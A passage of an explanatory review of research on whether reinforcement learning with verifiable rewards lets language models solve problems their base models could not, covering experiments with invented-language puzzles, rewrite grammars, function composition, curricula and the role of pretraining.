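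*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a summary by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team of its own study, concludes that RLVR steers the model towards lines of reasoning that the base model could have followed without it. The token counts are consistent with this conclusion, but they don't show that the base model would follow those lines in a feasible number of attempts.

### Why a few changed tokens can reflect a lot of learning

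The number of tokens changed in these experiments doesn't show how much the trained model learned. Suppose a chess master watches an amateur play and overrules two moves in each game. The amateur may have considered both of the master's moves and might now win most games, but knowing when to intervene and what to play takes all the master's skill. Similarly, the trained model reads the whole answer at every step, and the researchers have to run it to find out which tokens to change.

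A sequence of plausible choices can also be very improbable as a whole. If the base model picked the trained model's token half the time at each of 38 positions, it would make all 38 choices about once in 275 billion attempts. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because many of the changes only affect wording and the base model does solve some of the problems by itself.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the right token is harder than finding where the choice matters. A simple predictor using only the base model's output was very good at finding the positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most. But when the base model started with "Alright" and then used its own top choice wherever the two models disagreed, it scored 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when it used the trained model's choice. Most of the gain after the opening therefore depended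 on what the trained model had learned to choose.

### Rewarding confidence or correctness

Sharpening without a checker works only if the base model's more probable answers are also more often right. Tomihari and Sato show exactly how accuracy R on a problem changes as the power increases:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\text{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(r(x,y),\,\log p(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, the covariance is positive and accuracy rises; if they tend to be less probable, accuracy falls. In the earlier example where a popular wrong answer outnumbers the right one nine to one, power sampling with α = 4 reduces the chance of the right answer from 10% to about 0.015%.

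A wrong answer can also be the most likely one because it is short. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one. A ten-token guess with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 1 in 1,000, while a careful 500-token solution with 0.98 per token has about 1 in 24,000. Raising both totals to the power α = 4 makes the guess more than 300,000 times as likely as the solution.

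Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two kinds of reward using the same reinforcement learning method. One set of runs rewarded answers for their probability under the base model and the other rewarded correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 was as follows:

| Reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the base model | 63.5% | 19.6% |
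| Probability, with all answers scored at the same length | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correctness | 66.8% | 66.9% |

In a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the probability reward kept rising while accuracy first improved and then collapsed. The optimiser was working, so the problem was the objective. Scoring all answers at the same length removed most of the collapse, which confirms that the preference for short answers was the main cause. Mittal and colleagues suggest that sampling methods benefit from sharpening because they have too little computation to sharpen fully. Talwar and colleagues found much the same.

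On MATH500, the best checkpoint trained on probability was only about three points behind the one trained on correctness. The checker mattered more on harder problems. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and tested it on the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Training on correctness gave the best results. Training on probability also beat ordinary sampling if the researchers stopped it early, but power sampling from the original model did worse than ordinary sampling.

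These results are strong evidence against the view that RLVR only amplifies the base model's confidence. They are compatible with a broader kind of sharpening, in which RLVR picks out correct answers that the base model gives only occasionally.

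## Training on problems the base model never solves

If every rollout for a problem is wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Researchers have still trained models from no measured success to high accuracy by giving partial credit, adding easier problems or supplying a few written solutions. These experiments are the most direct test of the claim that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve in any feasible number of attempts. How strongly they support that claim depends on how rarely the model succeeded at the start and what other help it got during training.

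### Puzzles in an invented language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of programming problems called DELTA. Some come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, such as BRRB for blue, red, red, blue. A factory has only two kinds of machine. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end.

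The researchers replaced the game's pictures with a written language they invented, so the model saw no programs in that language during pretraining. They also created 14 new families of puzzles. The prompt explains the syntax and gives one short example. In the HAS family, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. In one failed answer to the BRRR puzzle, the plan was correct. It was to track how much of the sequence had appeared so far, a standard way to search text. But the answer left out the keyword that declares each puller, and its factory rejected the robot at the first wrong colour instead of continuing to look. Even with the keywords restored, the factory would have rejected RBRRR,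 which contains BRRR.

After training, the model wrote a factory that returns to an earlier stage of the search when it meets a wrong colour. So in this example, the base model already knew the general method but had to learn to carry it out correctly in an unfamiliar language.

### Credit for each test passed

Sun and colleagues first ran GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles and rewarded a program only if it passed every test. Training stalled, as one would expect with no successes to reinforce. They then set the reward to the share of tests passed. A program that passes seven tests out of ten earns 0.7, so GRPO can favor better attempts even if none is fully correct. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. One likely reason is that partial credit can reward useless programs. For example, a program that rejects every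 robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right result.

The researchers succeeded by using partial credit as a warm-up and then returning to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model ended up solving nearly 100% of the test puzzles.

The size of each batch helps explain how the model could learn from so few successes. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If one program in 10,000 were correct, the model would produce a correct one about once every 13 steps, or 35 times in 450 steps. A single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of about +3.9, so each one would have a large effect.

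Some of the learning behind the sudden rise can happen earlier. As in the earlier 20-step calculation, accuracy on each step can improve while accuracy on the whole task stays near zero. In the one-layer transformer that Huang and colleagues analyse, training on easier problems keeps improving the individual choices during a plateau, even after the model almost always solves those problems.

Sun and colleagues used the same tests in both phases of training. The warm-up gave the model no solution to copy and only used test results that the all-or-nothing reward discards. But it needed tests that can distinguish a nearly correct program from a hopeless one, and checking a mathematics answer against a stored one can't make that kind of distinction.

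The warm-up also failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape. Painters can add colours only at the end, so one solution is to mark where the tape ends, paint BR after the mark, and then move the original colours one by one from the front to the end. Partial credit rose a little during training, but no program passed all the tests.

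The researchers saw the same long plateau and sudden rise when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and when they trained the Qwen model on two other tasks. In one of those runs, accuracy collapsed when training continued after the rise.

### What zero successes in 128 attempts means

After 128 failures on one puzzle, we can be 95% confident only that the model's success rate on that puzzle is below about 2.3%. Across the 100 HAS puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts. If those attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate is below about 1 in 4,300.

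DELTA can't show that the base model's success rate started at exactly zero. The model might have produced a few correct programs if it had been given as many samples per problem as Wu and colleagues used to test ProRL. Still, an increase from less than 1 in 4,300 to near certainty is far larger than the benchmark comparisons usually show.

The unfamiliar syntax also makes the base model look weaker than it is, as the tool-call format did in Oh and colleagues' tests. A few more example programs in the Manufactoria prompt might have raised the base model's score above zero. RLVR taught the model to write correct programs in this language, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from better syntax and how much from better string matching.

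### How far the learned skill transfers

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, in which the model writes a Python program to predict where an object will be after bouncing inside a polygon. The base model could already solve some of the simplest problems, so this experiment can show how far a learned skill extends but cannot show whether RLVR can build a skill from nothing.

They trained the model on 6,000 of the simplest problems, divided among six families that included rotating containers, gravity and several objects at once. After about 200 steps of very low reward, accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70%. The trained model then produced fully correct programs at these rates:

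| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems of the same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Easy, one level above training | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

In the periodic problems, the starting conditions make the object keep repeating the same path. Sun and colleagues interpret the model's failure as an inability to find a qualitatively different solution that uses this repetition. But the physical laws are the same in every row of the table, so an accurate general simulator should solve the periodic problems too. The model may instead have learned to write programs that are accurate only for motions like those in its training problems.

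### Easier problems instead of partial credit

A curriculum of easier puzzles can also get training started, but only if they resemble the hard ones in the right way. Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model on very simple Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The first family required checking whether a tape matched a pattern, such as one or more repeats of RBR. The second required checking whether the tape, read as a binary number, exceeded a threshold. The two families were about equally difficult, but only pattern matching prepared the model for HAS. When the model trained on the binary-number puzzles instead, its success rate on HAS stayed low.

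Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same in a task with no useful partial credit. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. When the network had ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded before or during ordinary reinforcement learning.

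Methods that score the individual steps of an answer also failed. They estimate the value of a step by generating several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. If no continuation ever does, every step scores zero. In Manufactoria, by contrast, a program that fails overall can still pass some of the tests.

Prakash and Buvanesh then scored the steps with continuations from a stronger model that solved the task about 65% of the time. About half the steps now got a non-zero score, but the model being trained still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the stronger model's approach was too different from the weaker model's.

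Training did succeed when half the problems were networks with five branches of five points, even though the reward still depended only on the final path. Much easier networks didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer. With branches of only two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. Neither habit works on the large network. Training also succeeded with a mix of all the sizes, so the researchers didn't need to know in advance which easier problems would help.

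The helper that solved 65% of the large networks had trained only on networks with five branches of five points. Much of the ability to solve the hard problem therefore came from practice on easier ones. Once the model succeeded on some large networks, training on them could raise its accuracy further.

### A grammar in which every step can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer from scratch on data they generated, so that they would know exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning.

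Their data come from a grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more strings. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. A contraction reverses one of these steps. During pretraining, the model learned to predict random chains of single expansions and contractions. Its next task was to shorten a string until only the letter it came from was left:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

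The model had to write out every step within 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution made of single contractions fits within this limit. At level 2, it is one step too long, and the excess grows by one step per level, reaching four steps at level 5. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on new problems from levels 1 to 5.

The model could save space in two valid ways. A macro contraction combines steps that depend on each other, such as writing nds → a for nds → qs → a. A parallel contraction carries out independent steps together, as in ndiq → qs. The pretraining data contained neither. The model could also write contractions that don't follow from the rules. The reward checked only that each line began with the string at the end of the previous one and that the last letter was right, so an answer with invalid steps could still earn full reward.

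Before reinforcement learning, the model solved the following shares of 16 problems per level:

| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The base model failed all 32,768 attempts at levels 4 and 5 combined, which puts its average success rate there below about 1 in 11,000. After GRPO, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

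Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step the model wrote during training. Early successes used mostly single contractions, which became more reliable. Macro contractions began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. Discovery of new macros peaked at around iteration 10,000. By the end, the model had used most of its macros at earlier checkpoints, so it was not relying on finding a new one by chance for each problem.

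This is better evidence for new procedures than most benchmark results, because the researchers know that the pretraining data contained no compound contractions. But every compound contraction consists of rules the model had already learned, and much of the difficulty comes from the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the level 5 problems one step at a time, but probably not all of them, since it failed 6 of the 16 level 1 problems even in 1,024 attempts.

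The sampling method also matters. During training, the model chose each token from its five most probable options. If the researchers tested the base model with the same setting, it could never produce a solution that required a token outside those five, however many samples they drew.

Further experiments showed that the pretraining data had to contain more than the individual rules. When contractions were rare in the data, reinforcement learning never reliably produced compound ones. When contractions were more common, compound ones appeared earlier and more often. Abdulsalam and colleagues also made a dataset with the same share of contractions as one that had worked, but with fewer in a row, and training mostly failed again. The model seems to have needed examples of consecutive contractions before it could learn to combine them.

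### Why rejection fine-tuning kept invalid shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model with rejection fine-tuning, using the same problems, group size, optimiser and KL penalty as for GRPO. The model improved faster with rejection fine-tuning at first but then levelled off, while with GRPO it kept improving, and GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest levels.

Rejection fine-tuning produced many compound contractions, but a large share of them were invalid throughout training. GRPO produced few invalid contractions and many more valid ones, so its advantage didn't come from trying more of these shortcuts.

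The difference lies in what the two methods do with wrong answers. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a problem are correct, and that a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct rollouts and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the GRPO advantages of the rollouts that contain the shortcut add up to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The sum is positive if the shortcut appears in a larger share of the correct rollouts than of the wrong ones, and negative if it appears in a smaller share. The experiments used groups of four rollouts. If two are correct and two are wrong, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one correct rollout and both wrong ones. Its sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so GRPO makes it less common. Rejection fine-tuning discards the two wrong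 rollouts and trains the model to copy the two correct ones, including the one that contains the shortcut. A valid macro that appears in both correct rollouts and neither wrong one has a sum of +2 under GRPO.

Abdulsalam and colleagues show that rejection fine-tuning and GRPO would move the model in the same direction if samples were unlimited and updates were very small. This may be why rejection fine-tuning starts so well. They diverge in practice because real groups are small and the model repeatedly trains on any invalid steps in its few successful answers. A checker that verified every step would remove these answers before training, so GRPO's advantage might be smaller in formal proofs, where an invalid step makes the whole proof fail.

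### Compound steps in a larger model

The model could have memorised each macro in the grammar as a fixed string, so Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through logic gates. They replaced the gate names with unfamiliar tokens, then fine-tuned the model on examples that taught it what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. They also changed the variable names from problem to problem.

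As in the grammar, a length limit, here 128 tokens, made the harder problems impossible to finish one gate at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro and no invalid steps.

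The researchers counted how often the trained model used four such macros correctly on test circuits where they applied. In the table, ⊕ means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false and Y ⊕ ¬Y is always true:

| Macro | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
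| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names differed each time, so the model had learned operations rather than particular strings. It also extended them to a third macro, which training had never required. In that macro, as in the two it had practised, part of the expression is always true or always false and drops out. The fourth macro doesn't work this way, and the model never used it.

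All four identities were probably in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, since they are standard logic. Hiding the gate names made the identities harder to recall, but fine-tuning then taught the model what the gates did. RLVR may therefore have helped the model connect the new symbols with algebra it already knew. The model failed on the fourth identity, which is as standard as the others, and this is some evidence that it was doing more than recalling identities from pretraining.

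### A curriculum with a few written solutions

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applies a curriculum to ordinary mathematics problems and adds solutions written by another model. In each of three rounds, the researchers first test the current model three times on every training problem, with up to 256 attempts each time. They choose between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves only after many attempts or not at all, and fine-tune it on a teacher model's solutions to them. They then run GRPO on problems selected for difficulty, usually including enough solvable ones to provide successes.

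They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved. Gains far outnumbered losses, unlike in most of the earlier benchmark comparisons.

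The results vary by model. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum at 256 attempts on both AIME 2025 and MATH500. The paper's tables are consistent at 256 attempts but not for a single attempt. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 after the curriculum is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, distilled to write long chains of thought, solved 15.2% of MATH500 with one attempt and none of AIME 2024. The much smaller distilled model from which ProRL started averaged 54.5% in Wu and colleagues' mathematics tests. Many of the larger model's answers may have been cut off at the length limit or had the wrong format. The teacher's prompt specified complete solutions with a clearly marked final answer, so the models could have learned to finish and format their answers better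 from even a few dozen examples.

The main comparison is between the base models, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the choice of problems for GRPO. Because training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, the result is weaker evidence for discovery by reinforcement learning than the Manufactoria and grammar results, where the model had no solutions to copy.

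Written solutions can help so much because they give feedback on every step. Huang and colleagues prove that next-token prediction on step-by-step solutions can teach their simplified transformer to apply long lists of operations. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer cannot start learning from lists that long. Models might therefore also have learned the Manufactoria programs and the grammar's compound contractions by imitation if someone had written enough examples. RLVR didn't require written examples, but the researchers did have to supply informative tests or problems of suitable difficulty.

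## Learning to combine known skills

In the rewrite grammar, reinforcement learning taught a small model to merge steps it already knew. Several researchers have proposed more generally that a model learns individual skills from next-token prediction and learns to combine them through RLVR. If so, RLVR could add a great deal without adding any new individual step. A set of 25 functions gives 625 ordered pairs and nearly 10 million sequences of five. No training text covers all of these, but a model that had learned how to combine functions in general wouldn't need to have seen them all.

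### From single functions to pairs

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis with 25 functions that transform a string of letters. The functions had names such as func_16, which gave no clue to what they did.

In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function and asked for its output on a string. They kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. This taught the model to apply each function given only its name. No example combined two functions. In the second stage, the prompts showed only function names, and the reward depended only on the final string.

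Suppose f removes adjacent duplicate letters and g writes every letter twice. For the input "hello", f gives "helo", so g(f(x)) is "hheelloo". Applying g first gives "hheelllloo", which f then reduces to "helo". The model therefore has to recall both functions, apply the inner one first and copy the intermediate string exactly. If a third function then moves the first three letters to the end, the result at depth 3 is "elloohhe".

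Yuan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on single functions, pairs, or a mix, and built the test problems from functions left out of this training. Training on single functions alone raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer sequences. When the training problems included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on sequences of three and from 1% to about 15% on sequences of four, although the model had never practised either length.

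Training also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. At depth 3, the base model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers, for example by applying only one function, and misread it in more than a third. After training on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a function incorrectly.

With many samples per problem, the base model caught up on single functions and pairs, as in the usual crossing curves. On sequences of five, it fell further behind the model trained on the mix, whose lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points (about 64 of the 256 test problems) with 1,024. This is evidence for the second sense of "exceed". Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the gap, because each answer is a whole string.

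However, reinforcement learning may have produced some of this gain by undoing a narrow habit. The base model had just been fine-tuned only on single-function problems, which may have taught it to expect one function per problem, even though Llama had almost certainly read a lot of code with nested functions in pretraining. A few worked examples of nesting in the prompt might have recovered part of the gain.

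### Rejection fine-tuning and transfer

The researchers also trained the same base model on the same pairs with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning. That model reached 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on sequences of three, compared with 64% and 27% after reinforcement learning on pairs. Invalid shortcuts held back rejection fine-tuning in the rewrite grammar, but they are a less likely cause here because a wrong method rarely produces the right string. This comparison is also less closely matched than the one in the grammar, because the two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes.

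Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the training helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14. They first fine-tuned a model on basic Countdown skills and the string functions, then ran reinforcement learning only on string problems. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% when some string problems combined two functions, but only to 20% when none did. A model without the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. Practice in combining skills therefore carried over to a different task, but only when the model already had that task's basic skills.

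### Skills that did not combine

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result with arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on evaluation problems, where the model has to find the result of a series of operations, and inversion problems, where it has to find the unknown starting number.

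The researchers then chained such problems, so that the answer to one part was used in the next, and ran GRPO on chains of three to five parts. If the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, accuracy on the longer chains rose substantially. If it had included only separate problems, accuracy didn't improve at all, even though the model had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string experiments.

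In another of their tests, reinforcement learning taught a model to choose between methods in its fine-tuning data but not to discover methods missing from it. A model fine-tuned only on solutions that work forwards scored 97.1% on long evaluation problems but 10.7% on long inversion problems. Reinforcement learning left the inversion score at 11.0%, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols. When the fine-tuning data mixed forward and backward solutions, reinforcement learning raised overall accuracy from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because the model learned which method suits which problem.

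Several of the researchers behind DELTA had earlier reported a similar failure in mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, but with each training problem needing only one of the two. In one case the skills were finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. A test problem then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

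$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1),\qquad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is x² + 1. Training produced no gain on this combination. In other cases, accuracy on a single skill rose by as much as 70 points, while accuracy on the combination usually rose by 6 points or less. Accuracy on two combinations rose more, by 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced either skill in those pairs with a similar one, the gains shrank, which suggests that the two skills must fit together closely.

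### Why the experiments disagree

The designs differ in which combinations the model met and when:

| Experiment | Combinations in fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning problems | Result on longer or combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Near zero at depth 3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs | About 30% at depth 3 |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | No improvement |
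| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large improvement |
| Sun and colleagues | No added fine-tuning | Separate skills | Usually little or no gain |

Like the string experiment on single functions, OMEGA found that training a model on separate skills doesn't teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. Some models trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 into a list. Others trained on sequences, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], deleting the item at position 0, then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

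Training on sequences improved both sequences and single operations, whereas training on single operations helped little with sequences. This held for a Qwen, an OLMo and a Llama model. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate over a long sequence, as in the earlier 20-step calculation. Sequences also produce intermediate states that may never appear in single-operation problems. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest for a kind of tree whose branches the model must work out separately and then merge. Every model was nearly perfect on the single operations for that tree, so more practice on them couldn't have closed the gap.

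He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on step-by-step solutions written by a program. The model did well on problems as long as those in its training data but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning worked better. This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that both the problems and the training method matter.

The conflict with *Select and Improve* is harder to resolve, but much of it may be due to the size of the first increase in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs. Their base model already solved about 5% of sequences of three, a rate at which 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success, and it presumably solved more of the pairs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of three to five parts, and only the model with two-part examples had an intermediate step.

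Guessing may also have mattered. When a model guesses among 11 symbols, 53% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one lucky success. GRPO then reinforces the text of those lucky rollouts, which could outweigh the reinforcement from the few that solved the chain. The model was also much smaller than Llama, and the training set had 1,024 problems instead of 50,000. Running reinforcement learning on two-part chains, with no chains in the fine-tuning data, would test whether the jump was the main problem.

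Model size alone probably isn't the explanation. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) studied program writing with 119 basic operations and models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. It found that fine-tuning established the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of fine-tuning examples was enough to establish the ability if no shortcut could replace the full combination, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect.

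### The edge of competence

Two groups have tried to find a rule that predicts when reinforcement learning will extend a model's abilities. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. In testing, they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

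On new problems with 2 to 10 operations, all four runs raised pass@1 but none raised pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just outside the pretraining range, and the base model solved some of them. Training on these problems raised pass@128 both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard.

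Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves within k attempts, and retesting during training because the range shifts. The common filter that keeps problems with success rates between 20% and 80% would discard the hardest of these problems.

On this account, Yue and colleagues found no gains at large k because pretraining had already covered mathematics and programming well, while the string experiments produced gains because the base model had plenty of room to improve. But Zhang and colleagues' pretraining data already contained chains of up to 10 operations. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can lengthen chains, as in *Select and Improve* with two-part examples, but not whether it can teach a model to form chains in the first place.

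A second experiment varied what pretraining covered. The models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model didn't learn to solve problems there. At 1%, it learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations. As with Countdown, the model needed a small amount of basic skill from pretraining, but it didn't need to have seen the longer combinations in that setting.

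Next-token prediction can also help a model learn to combine skills it already has. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, adding a stage of next-token prediction on problems at the edge of the model's ability before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### Having the parts and finding a whole solution

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates two things that a single test score mixes together. One is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest feasible k. The other is whether it can carry out each part when given the right intermediate state and told which operation to perform. Since one missing part can spoil the whole solution, Qu scores the parts by the weakest:

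$$\hat c(x)=\min_j q_j(x)$$

where q_j(x) is the chance that the model performs the j-th part of problem x correctly.

Qu describes three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model has the parts needed for a solution and already produces some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes these more frequent, which mostly raises pass@k at small k. In the composition-limited regime, the model has the parts but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at large k too, if training produces at least a few complete solutions. In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks at least one part and must be taught it first. If a model seems to produce complete solutions without having the parts, Qu suspects that the measurement is misleading, since the model may be using another method or recalling an answer.

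To test this, Qu trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Starting from 58214, F gives 82145 and G then gives 12145. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G, and the reward required every intermediate string to be right. The table gives pass@1 on new problems before and after 150 updates of GRPO, in per cent:

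| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from GRPO. *Select and Improve* reported the same failure, but lucky guesses complicated its result. With 100 examples of combinations, all three models improved greatly. For Qwen2.5 with 300 combinations, pass@64 rose from 53.3% to 97.1%, so the gains went beyond reliability.

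Gemma is the exception in the third row. Qu later examined the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start from. So a score of zero on a test set of 150 problems doesn't show that a model will never succeed during training.

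These results are stronger evidence for the importance of sampling some complete solutions than for the three regimes. The models in the second row scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone, so by Qu's measure they lacked that part. Yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, which was the only context that mattered, and they improved under GRPO. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show whether measuring the parts improves the prediction, and offers no principled way to set the boundaries between regimes.

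### Reinforcement learning from early pretraining checkpoints

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* examines how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning becomes useful. The researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no written solutions to the training problems. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints never improved, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

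Reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems. A model four times as large scored higher before and after training but improved no more than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and other reasoning text to pretraining considerably increased the gain from reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that pretraining has to supply the component skills, but such text also contains complete solutions to similar problems, which may have caused the increase instead.

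Fine-tuning on written solutions still gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning when each GSM8K-style problem had many solutions, 23 on average. Seeing several ways to solve the same problem apparently taught the model a variety of approaches that it didn't find through its own attempts.

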